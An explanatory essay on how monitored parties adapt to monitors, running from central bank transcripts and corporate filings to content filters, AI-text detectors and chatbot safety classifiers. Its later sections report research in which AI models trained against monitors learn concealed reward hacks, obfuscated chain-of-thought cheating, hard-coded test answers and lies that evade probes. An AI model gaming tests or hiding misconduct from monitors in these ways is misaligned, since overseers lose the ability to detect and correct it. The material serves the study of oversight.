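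There is little evidence on how often freedom of information laws discourage officials from writing down candid advice. When a House of Commons committee reviewed Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2012, former senior officials told it that civil servants had become more reluctant to do so. The committee could not conclude with any certainty that the Act was responsible. Officials' impressions are hard to check, and those who oppose disclosure have a reason to emphasise its harms.

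A request that produces no documents looks the same whether officials deleted them, talked instead of writing, or never discussed the matter. Counting archived documents doesn't solve the problem, because email and messaging apps changed how officials work around the time many countries adopted these laws. To measure the effect, researchers would need a full record of officials' discussions from before and after the officials learned that the public might read it, which the US central bank produced by accident.

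### A committee that discovered its own transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Since the 1970s, staff had taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over them, but only after transcribing nearly everything and archiving the transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the central bank to be more open. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect it to publish future ones too.

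Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested for this harm and for a possible benefit. The benefit, which economists call the discipline effect, is that members who expect outsiders to judge their expertise may prepare more thoroughly. They may also avoid saying anything that could later look foolish, which leads to conformity.

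Each meeting had two main discussions where these effects could appear. Members first described the economic outlook, mostly from prepared remarks. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. Hansen and colleagues studied meetings between 1989 and 1997, comparing how the 19 members who were serving when the news came out behaved before and after it.

| Average change per member | Economic outlook | Policy discussion |
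|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −16% |
| Questions | −3% (not significant) | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

Members spoke for longer and cited more data, but they questioned one another less in the policy discussion. They seem to have replaced some of the debate with prepared speeches.

These averages do not prove that publication was the cause. The economy and the subjects under discussion changed over the same years, and after 1993 staff began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability. If they removed short interjections, members would appear to have spoken less often even if they had not.

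#### Newer and longer-serving members

Hansen and colleagues therefore looked at who changed most. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from a published remark than members with decades at the central bank, who already have reputations. If concern for reputation drove the changes, newcomers should have changed more. Comparing members within the same meetings also removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as a recession or an editor who cut all members' interjections at the same rate.

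Newcomers changed more than experienced colleagues. Their use of numbers in the outlook discussion rose by an extra 48% of the earlier average, relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience. They also covered a wider range of topics there, as one would expect if they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions, again relative to experienced colleagues. They also kept to fewer topics and became less likely to use language associated with dissent from Greenspan's proposal.

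Two checks make parts of this less certain. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant occurred. Newcomers' use of numbers in the outlook discussion rose by a similar amount, although the rise was not statistically significant and most other measures showed no such pattern. They attribute this increase to chance. The dissent result came from a statistical model that predicts disagreement from the topics a member raises. When they used an existing hand-coded record of dissent instead, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

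#### Whether the committee gained

More preparation improves a discussion, but conformity makes it less informative. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether the topics that member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that the discipline effect, which led members to prepare more, was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

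The largest estimates of newcomers' influence compare what a member said about policy at one meeting with what others said at the next. But a newcomer who repeats the committee's usual topics will also resemble what the committee discusses next time, so conformity could raise a score meant to measure influence. A second measure compares a member's remarks on the economic outlook with others' remarks on policy later the same day. Conformity is less likely to inflate this measure, because newcomers' remarks on the outlook had become less like their colleagues'. On this measure, newcomers' influence over the whole committee still rose, but by only 2% to 7%, and the evidence that they gained influence over Greenspan was weak.

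Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Their measures all come from the transcripts, and testing that independently would require a way to judge the decisions themselves.

Members could also have moved their candid discussions elsewhere. The committee's rules discourage the whole group from meeting informally, but Greenspan used to visit the governors, who worked in the same buildings, one at a time in the week before a meeting. These visits do not explain the changes in the transcripts, because the results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of the analysis. Nobody recorded the private conversations, so whether they became more frequent after 1993 is unknown.

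The Bank of England has since built this trade-off into its rules. Its rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Members still have a reason to prepare, and they can test half-formed ideas in private. But outsiders can't check whether the statements reflect the debate that led to them.

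### Company filings and a published word list

Central bankers had to guess how future readers would judge them, but companies can know more precisely what readers of their annual reports will look for, because some investors use programs that count negative words.

Early programs often used a general-purpose word list from Harvard that suited finance poorly. A company that mentions a "liability" is usually describing its accounts, not admitting fault. Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *When is a Liability not a Liability?*, found that almost three-quarters of the negative words the Harvard list picked out in annual reports were not typically negative in a financial context. They compiled a better list, published in a leading journal in 2011. Investors could then measure a company's tone more accurately, and companies could see which words to avoid.

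In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested whether companies used that knowledge. They estimated how often programs read each company's filings from logs of bulk downloads and from whether investors with AI capabilities owned its shares. They then compared how often the filings used words from the new list and words from the Harvard list, before and after 2011.

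The older list serves as a control. A company that has a good year will use fewer negative words of every kind, and so will a company that adopts a more cheerful style for human readers. A company that writes for programs using the new list has a particular reason to avoid the words on that list. Invented changes in the number of negative words per 10,000 illustrate the comparison:

| Filings | Words on the new list | Words on the Harvard list | Difference |
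|---|---|---|---|
| Programs read them often | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Programs read them rarely | −6 | −5 | −1 |

Subtracting one difference from the other gives 14 words, the estimated reduction due to machine readers. In the real filings, Cao and colleagues also found that after 2011, companies with more machine readers cut their use of words on the new list relative to words on the old one.

The reduction was larger among companies that needed to raise outside finance and so had more to gain from a favourable score. It was smaller among companies at higher risk of lawsuits, which fits the deterrence condition because shareholders can sue over a misleading report. Cao and colleagues found a similar response after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account. Companies with many machine readers also made their filings easier for software to process,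 apparently because they wanted programs to read their reports and score them favourably.

Companies were not randomly assigned machine readers, and those that many programs follow may also have better-informed advisers. The control list accounts for general differences in tone between companies, but not for the possibility that advisers learned of the new list and expected human analysts to adopt it. Loughran and McDonald had also posted a draft online in January 2009, so if any companies reacted early, the change measured after 2011 understates the full response.

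Avoiding a word is not necessarily misconduct. A report that replaces "loss" with a milder phrase may give a careful human reader the same facts, while a program that counts words will rate the company too favourably. Cao and colleagues measured this change in language, which is gaming if the company's prospects have not improved, but their finding does not show that companies concealed more bad news.

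The list may also have become less informative over time. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* inferred the meanings of words from the words around them, and found that the negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list became less negative in annual reports. This could happen if companies reserved those words for routine warnings, but it could also result from ordinary changes in financial language.

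#### Writing for language models

A language model reads whole passages, so swapping a few words should do less to change its assessment. Investors have a reason to try such models. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that adding regulatory filings made models' stock recommendations perform better, and attributed this to the filings' standard format and reliability. But in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models' earnings forecasts from quarterly reports stayed close to the analysts' consensus and did not consistently beat individual analysts.

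A company can now also test its wording before it publishes. With a word list, a manager could count the words to avoid but could only guess how readers would react to the revised text. With a language model, the manager can generate 50 versions of a paragraph that state the same facts, ask the model to rate each one, and publish the highest-rated version. This works best if investors use the same model or one that reacts similarly. Computer scientists have formal models of this contest between a writer and a classifier.

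*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) demonstrates most of these steps for research purposes. It uses language models to rewrite companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, and estimates how each change in wording would alter the analysts' expectations. The paper notes that managers could use the technique to choose among framings of the same message, but no published study appears to have measured whether they do. A study modelled on the 2011 comparison would be harder to carry out, because a language model has no fixed list of words for researchers to count.

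## Output filters and users who reword to pass them

A filter scores a piece of text or other output and blocks or flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, whereas investors' programs only rate a company's wording. Email services filter spam, social media platforms filter posts, and AI companies filter what their chatbots write.

A filter checks everything, so users have to change the text to get past it. They can't wait for an unmonitored day, as polluters near an air monitor could. AI models can also adapt this way through training, but in the cases below, the users adapt.

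Like any monitor, filters miss some violations (false negatives). They also block some text that breaks no rule (false positives). If users don't change what they write, a stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If users reword their text to pass, it also matters how much work the rewording takes and which users have to do it.

### A game between a filter and its users

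Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled the contest as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, which accepts or rejects inputs, and wants its decisions to be correct for the original inputs. The Contestant sees the classifier and may alter his input before it is scored. He wants to be accepted, but the alteration itself subtracts from his payoff. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so passing is worth 2.

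Suppose a platform scores posts from 1 to 10 and passes those that score 5 or more. Posts that deserve at least a 5 comply with its rules. Users can reword a post to raise its score, but each added point means losing one unit of time or clarity, and passing is worth two units to them. A user whose post deserves a 3 can therefore raise its score to 5 and break even. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a user leaves the text alone, but the example is simpler if the user rewords it. Every post that deserves a 3 or more then passes, including the posts at 3 and 4, which break the rules.

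The platform can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 7. The author of a post that deserves a 4 would now need three points of disguise, which is more than passing is worth, and so gives up. The effective threshold is 5 again, but honest users whose posts deserve a 5 or a 6 must now reword them too, to gain the 2 points or 1 point they need to pass.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it, whether or not they would choose to pay. With one user at each score from 1 to 10, the platform's options look like this:

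| Threshold | Posts that pass | Errors | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and above | 2 rule-breaking posts pass | 0 |
| 6 | 4 and above | 1 rule-breaking post passes | 0.17 |
| 7 | 5 and above | None | 0.5 |
| 8 | 6 and above | 1 honest post fails | 1.0 |

A threshold of 8 is worse than 7 for both the platform and honest users. Between 5 and 7, the platform gains accuracy only by making honest users work harder to pass. Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds generally when larger increases in the score take more effort and lowering it takes none. They argue that earlier research, by seeking the most accurate classifier, chose the option that burdens honest people most. A platform that cares about its users might choose 6 to limit that burden.

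The burden may also fall unevenly. If some honest users need 2 units of effort for each point of disguise, perhaps because they write in a second language, those at 5 need 4 units to reach a threshold of 7, so they give up and the filter blocks them. Milli and colleagues showed that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the burden and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrated this with credit score data.

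Choosing the right threshold was easy here because the effort of rewording was known and the same for every user, and the scores lay on a single line. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier when that effort has a simple structure, but showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to solve it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve.

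A platform could try to stop users from gaming its classifier by keeping the classifier secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that the secrecy would last, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from which inputs pass. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to find out why the filter rejected their input.

### Disguises that spoil the message

Raising the threshold worked in the example because disguise took a fair amount of effort. If each point of disguise took 0.1 units of effort instead of 1, users would be willing to add up to 20 points, twice the length of the scale, and every post would pass at any threshold. If each point took 4 units, they would add at most half a point, and the platform would hardly need to adjust the threshold.

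How much a user loses by rewording depends largely on what the filter checks. Users can usually change surface features such as spelling, particular words or sentence length without losing the message. Companies that removed words on a published list from their filings could still report the same results. If the filter checks what the text tells or offers its reader, the user may have to remove what made the text worth sending.

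Hardt and colleagues built a classifier that accounts for how much a spammer loses by changing each attribute of a review, and tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change some attributes, but removing a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of posting the review. The classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming. The researchers roughly estimated the spammers' losses rather than measuring them, but the method still performed well when they allowed for errors in the estimates.

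Disguising a message can also make it harder for people to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) studied this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, using 20 false statements about COVID-19. Algospeak is wording that people use to hide their meaning from a platform's software but not from other people. The researchers disguised each statement in seven ways, with five degrees of alteration, and asked seven language models to judge whether a statement was misinformation and to reconstruct the original words.

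Heavier disguise reduced detection in nearly every combination of model and method. It usually also made the words harder to recover, though less consistently. For GPT-4o-mini, the two kinds of disguise that needed the least alteration to escape detection made the text unintelligible with even less, so a spammer who wants to reach millions of strangers can't use them.

But language models stood in for the human readers, and they received each statement without context. Fillies and colleagues point out that people who share a culture or have talked before can understand much more heavily disguised messages. A filter that reads content is therefore more effective against messages meant for the general public than against messages within a group that has its own vocabulary.

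### Coded vocabulary on social media

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags popular in communities that promote eating disorders. For other tags, it added warnings and links to help. People could still post the tags. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. People mostly stopped using the banned terms and switched to altered spellings, according to the university's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). The 17 restricted tags gave rise to hundreds of new ones, an average of about 40 variants each.

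Posts with the altered tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. Georgia Tech concluded in its headline that banning words makes the problem worse, which is more than these figures show. The most committed users may have been the quickest to adopt new spellings, and their posts might have drawn more responses under any tag. Calculating a displacement share would also require knowing how many people stopped posting, or never found the community, because of the restrictions.

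Other evidence suggests that moderation can help despite evasion. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter, let echo chambers form and amplify pro-anorexia content. The platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moderation. Moderation also includes much more than blocking search terms.

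Altered spellings are still common enough that researchers have to plan for them. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) used software that finds near-identical strings to identify relevant hashtags on TikTok, then checked the matches by hand. A platform can use the same method to make respelling less effective, but it doesn't help against a completely new word, because the spelling doesn't resemble the word it replaces.

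Griffiths and colleagues also analysed 250 posts under popular hashtags for recovery from eating disorders. Half contained elements that encourage eating disorders, such as comparisons of weight. Some users may be using these hashtags to hide harmful material from filters, much as the hauler declared industrial waste as household waste. However, people trying to recover may also post such images without thinking about filters, and the study did not try to distinguish these motives.

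#### How much of it is evasion

Two recent studies of Chinese platforms counted coded language in harmful content. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos that the apps Douyin and Kwai recommended to teenagers. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined arguments among fans of otome games, a type of romance game, and found some form of disguise in nearly 40% of the abusive passages on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

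About two-thirds of the disguised passages on Weibo used the community's own slang and memes, while respelling and emoji were much less common. Fans would probably use much of this slang even without a filter, so 40% is better read as the share of abuse that a word list could miss than as the share that people deliberately disguised. The false negative rate on Weibo was 19.8%. Posts with coded abuse attracted an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for direct abuse. As with the Instagram figures, this doesn't necessarily mean that disguise makes abuse more popular. Moderators may remove direct abuse sooner, which would give it less time to collect comments.

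Some communities show little sign of evasion. In *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction*, Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied drug-related hashtags on TikTok and closely examined 351 representative videos. Of these, 34% advocated recovery and only 6.5% showed active drug use. The researchers concluded that most of the hashtags reflected communities forming naturally rather than widespread attempts to evade moderation. Their sample came from videos that TikTok's algorithm was showing to the public, so it would leave out whatever moderators had already removed and much of what users had successfully hidden.

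People who use coded words are often not the ones the filter was meant to stop. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) notes that vulnerable users also rely on coded language to protect themselves. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, a study of online advice on reducing the harm from drug use, points out that if people who give this advice disguise their words to avoid a keyword filter, the advice becomes less clear, and those who need it may not find it. A filter that cannot tell advice from promotion therefore places a social burden on readers as well as writers.

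### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers, publishers and employers increasingly use software to check whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared how often commercial detectors labelled human writing as AI-written (false positives) and AI writing as human-written (false negatives).

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should first set a limit on one kind of error and then look for a detector that meets it. They found that only one detector, Pangram, could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. Even at that rate, 50 of every 10,000 students who wrote their own essays would be wrongly suspected. Chicago Booth, the business school where the research took place, reports that the commercial detectors were less accurate on passages of under 50 words.

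Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and were written before 2022, so AI is very unlikely to have written any of them. For the AI passages, Epoch gave three recent models either a basic prompt or five samples of an author's work to imitate.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
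|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a basic prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI text imitating a scientific author, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors were nearly perfect on text that nobody had tried to make look human, and considerably weaker once the style changed. The low false positive rates are encouraging, but zero errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, slightly above the cap that Jabarian and Imas used. Epoch counted a "Mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

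*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested software that rewrites AI text to make it appear human, which Epoch did not. It used 2,568 pairs of original and rewritten passages. For the recent passages, rewriting lowered Pangram's average score to between 0.03 and 0.04, on a scale where 1 means certainly AI. Pangram's and GPTZero's rankings of these passages were similar before rewriting (a correlation of 0.74) but only weakly related afterwards (0.19), so a teacher couldn't settle a doubtful case by consulting a second detector.

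The rewriting also lengthened the average passage from 180 to 229 words and left it with fewer long words, less academic vocabulary and more repetition. A demanding reader might consider this worse writing, but the essay can still answer the question, and the student mainly needs a finished essay to hand in. A spammer loses far more by removing the link from a message.

Improving the detectors would not be enough, because they look for traces of how someone produced a text, and a user can remove those traces without changing what the text is for. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test of two detectors that use statistical patterns in word choice. With a false positive rate of 1%, they caught 91% to 94% of text that came directly from a model, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. It isn't always clear whether they should have flagged the remaining rewritten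 text. A school that forbids any use of AI would count it as missed, but one that allows help with grammar might not want it flagged.

Outside such tests, the false negative rate is usually unknown. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used GPTZero and Pangram on university applications, but could not meaningfully estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which applicants had used AI. When the study also counted "Mixed" verdicts and GPTZero's lower-confidence verdicts, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. A fall in flagged essays from one year to the next could mean either less use of AI or more rewriting.

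### Safety classifiers on chatbots

AI companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making weapons, but users have repeatedly found ways around this training. Anthropic therefore added separate filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The name refers to a constitution, a written set of rules on which kinds of content are allowed and forbidden. Anthropic used the rules to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the chatbot's output.

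The classifiers are meant to judge content, which should make disguise difficult. A user who wants dangerous instructions needs an answer complete and clear enough to follow, and those qualities also make it easier for a classifier to recognise.

When it announced the system, Anthropic reported that 86% of a set of automated attacks succeeded against the unprotected chatbot and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 everyday conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Most of these were probably false positives, though some may have been correct. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

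At a success rate of 4.4%, a user who made 16 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a user who fails for one reason is likely to fail again for the same reason, though users may also learn from their failures. The calculation still shows a weakness of filters that only block messages. In the deterrence condition, a detected violation leads to a penalty, but a user whose message is merely blocked loses only a little time and can try again. A company can add a penalty by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, although this also punishes honest users whom the filter has wrongly flagged several times.

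#### Reading both sides of the conversation

Anthropic's next version, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. A classifier that sees only the question or only the answer can miss what the exchange is about.

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing power, so the new system works in two stages. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that runs on the chatbot's internal calculations, screens every exchange. Only the suspicious ones go to the second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier that runs on the exchange itself.

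Some invented figures show how this saves money. Suppose the probe costs 1 unit per exchange and the second stage costs 24. If the probe sends 5% of exchanges to the second stage, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 24, or 2.2 units, instead of 24. If the second stage wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless exchanges it receives, the system blocks only about 0.1% of all harmless exchanges (2% of 5%). The drawback is that both stages must catch a harmful exchange. If the probe catches 99% of them and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. The probe has to err on the side of suspicion because the second stage never sees the exchanges the probe doesn't flag.

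Anthropic compared four systems, including its own reconstruction of the earlier one, and reports that the two-stage system with the probe was the most robust and the cheapest to run, with an acceptable rate of refusals. It measured refusals in ordinary use during the first week after each system's release. To test robustness, it asked people to look for weaknesses, and some of them got past the filters. Anthropic designed, ran and reported these comparisons itself, so they are not independent.

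*Constitutional Classifiers++* also measures how long testers needed to find a serious weakness and how many they found per thousand queries. These figures are more informative than a success rate on a fixed set of attacks because they come close to measuring the effort a disguise takes, which determines who passes in Hardt and colleagues' game. But in that game every user has to put in the effort for each disguise. If one person spends weeks finding a way past a filter and then publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the company closes the gap.

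## What happens when an AI model is trained against its monitor

When a developer uses a monitor's score to train a model, ways of getting past the monitor can emerge without anybody looking for them, because training makes whatever passes the monitor more common. People trying to get past a chatbot's filter, by contrast, have to think of a disguise and test it.

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at tasks such as programming. The model attempts each task many times, and a program or a second model gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those with the highest rewards. This works well when the reward tracks what the developer wants, but a model can also earn reward through a shortcut that doesn't do the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the developer wants a function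 that doubles its input but only tests whether it turns 3 into 6, a program that always returns 6 earns the same reward as a correct one.

### The penalised reward

A developer with a monitor that recognises hacks can subtract its score from the reward:

reward = task reward − λ × monitor score.

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward a suspicious attempt loses. Here are invented averages for three ways of handling a programming task. The honest solution sometimes fails because the task is hard. The open hack always passes, but the model's reasoning reveals it. The concealed hack passes slightly less often than the open one but looks much less suspicious.

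| | Task reward | Monitor score | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open hack | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.8 |
| Concealed hack | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, the open hack earns the most reward. The concealed hack earns the most at penalty weights between about 0.14 and 1.5, and the honest solution earns the most at a weight of 2.

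This is the deterrence condition again, with the monitor's score in place of the detection probability and λ in place of the fine. Before the penalty, the concealed hack gets 0.3 more reward than the honest solution, so it ends up with less only when 0.2 × λ exceeds 0.3, or λ exceeds 1.5. A large λ can make up for weak detection, but only if the monitor scores the concealed hack higher than the honest solution. False alarms raise the λ required. If honest solutions scored 0.1 on average, λ would have to exceed 3.

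Training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model makes eight attempts at a task: five open hacks, two honest solutions and one concealed hack. If each earns the average reward for its type, the mean reward is about 0.59. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the group's mean. The concealed hack scores 0.21 above the mean, the honest solutions 0.01 above and the open hacks 0.04 below, so training strengthens the concealed hack most. If none of the eight attempts had been a concealed hack, the honest solutions would have scored highest and training would have strengthened them instead.

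All of this can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone and has no information about the monitor. During training, the model may produce some hacks that look less suspicious than others, and the penalised reward makes those more common. The waste hauler in the earlier examples, by contrast, weighed the risk of a fine before dumping a load.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues on a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, which write a chain of thought before they act. The model received partly written software and had to get it to pass all its unit tests (small automatic checks of the code). It alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files.

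The researchers first ran a monitor without letting it affect the reward. They gave GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, a simple prompt and had it read the reasoning, actions and final output of the model being trained. It was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly all the tasks. Both became widespread before the researchers noticed them and fixed the bugs that made them possible.

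A second monitor, given the model's actions but not its reasoning, caught far fewer hacks and almost none that the first had missed. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. A reviewer who sees only the code has to work out what each change is for, which gets harder as the code gets longer.

The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the chain of thought triggered the monitor. The resulting model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. Researchers call this obfuscation, because the misconduct continues without the signs the monitor detects.

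Undetected cheating rose by less than detected cheating fell, so the displacement share was between 0 and 1 and the penalty reduced total cheating. But the penalty also made the monitor nearly useless, and a developer with no other way to identify hacks would have concluded that cheating had almost stopped. In this experiment, however, the monitor read only the chain of thought. A monitor that also read the code might have caught some of the remaining hacks.

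### The same score after very different training runs

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested whether a developer can tell from the monitor's score if a penalty has worked. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They trained it to write short Python programs and rewarded it for passing one test that it could see. The usual hack was to write the expected answer into the program, like the function that always returns 6. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

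They built four monitors. The first was a probe that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), like the probe in Anthropic's two-stage filter. Two others measured how early the model had settled on its answer by cutting its chain of thought short, asking for a program at that point, and checking how often it matched the model's final program. A model can copy the expected answer as soon as it has read the test, so early agreement suggests a hack. One of these monitors made five cuts and the other made one, a quarter of the way through. The fourth monitor was a language model that rated how suspicious each attempt looked.

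Zhou and Tao first tested the monitors offline, on 256 attempts from a model trained without a monitor. They measured the chance that a monitor would score a random hack above a random non-hack, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.775 and the two early-answer monitors scored 0.751 and 0.732, all above the required 0.65. The language model monitor scored 0.505, so they dropped it.

The researchers then trained three models against each of the remaining monitors. The three models differed only in their random seed, a number that determines a model's starting point and the random choices it makes while writing. At the end of training, the researchers examined 128 attempts from each model.

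| Monitor in the reward | Hacks, first seed | Hacks, second seed | Hacks, third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answers, five cuts | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| Early answers, one cut | 93% | 13% | 9% |
| Probe | 95% | 97% | 96% |

In all six runs with an early-answer monitor, the median score at the end of training was zero. All six would have looked successful by that measure, including the three in which nearly every attempt was a hack. The average score was no better a guide. With the one-cut monitor, the run that hacked 93% of the time averaged 0.02, while the two runs that hacked much less averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

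The probe failed because the training software read it at a different position from the one used in the offline test. Zhou and Tao had tested it at the end of the model's code, but the software read it a little later, after adding a short exchange about whether the model had answered truthfully. At that position the probe's score was almost zero from the first recorded step, so it produced practically no penalty. These three runs are weak evidence of how well a working probe would do, but they show that a monitor can pass a test on saved examples and have practically no effect once training begins.

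The median was zero partly because of how Zhou and Tao designed the penalty. They penalised an attempt only if its score was above the average for its group, which pushes the early-answer score down without setting a level at which to stop. A score near zero was therefore easy to reach. This doesn't explain their main finding, that the same score accompanied very different amounts of hacking.

#### How far the result extends

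Zhou and Tao used one small model, one kind of task and three seeds per monitor. That is enough to show that a low score can accompany either outcome, but not to show how often each occurs or which monitor is better. They also trained every model under settings where earlier research had found hacking to be common.

The better runs still hacked in 9% to 16% of attempts. Longer training might have made them hack almost constantly, since one of the other runs began doing so only at step 96 of 120. But the better runs could still pass the visible test, and 70% to 79% of the attempts that passed it also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs dominated by hacking.

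It is also unclear whether the early-answer monitors reduced hacking at all. Zhou and Tao had only one run without a monitor, which ended with 98% hacks. Three other runs had an inert probe, so they also lacked a working monitor. All four ended in near-constant hacking, as did three of the six runs with a working monitor. If the monitors had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would still occur by chance about one time in six.

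### When training leads to honesty

In the invented example, training led to the honest solution when the penalty was heavy enough or when the model never tried a concealed hack. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment about lying.

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. A rater who can't check the facts may prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth. Cundy and Gleave considered a developer that gives its raters a lie detector and sends any answer the detector flags to a more careful and expensive reviewer. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant has a log of the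 company's app recommending unsuitable content to children. The deceptive answer is that nothing unusual has happened.

The researchers trained the detector, a probe that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, on 5% of the examples. They then simulated the raters' choices by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. A model that could escape detection therefore still got the highest reward by lying.

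If the detector caught lies at random with probability p, a lie would earn an average reward of 2 × (1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p. That is less than the reward of 1 for an honest answer whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies. With one common training method, however, models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. The detector missed some kinds of lie more than others, and training could favour the kinds it missed.

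Three things determined whether the models ended up honest:

- The detector's accuracy. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a trained model lied in 8% of its answers. With one that caught 57%, another model lied in 93%.
- Regularisation, a further penalty for drifting away from a trusted reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strong regularisation brought lying close to zero, while weak regularisation left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. It mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%.
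- The training method. The models that lied most had learned by writing new answers and receiving a reward for each. Models that learned from a fixed set of answer pairs lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detection.

Cundy and Gleave explain the last result by what each method lets a model explore. A model that writes several answers to the same question, as in the group of eight attempts above, gets direct feedback on which ones do well. A model that learns from fixed pairs sees only one lie per question, so it can't easily learn what separates lies that pass from those that don't. A similar explanation may apply to accurate detectors. When a detector misses very few lies, the training data contains too few successful ones to learn from.

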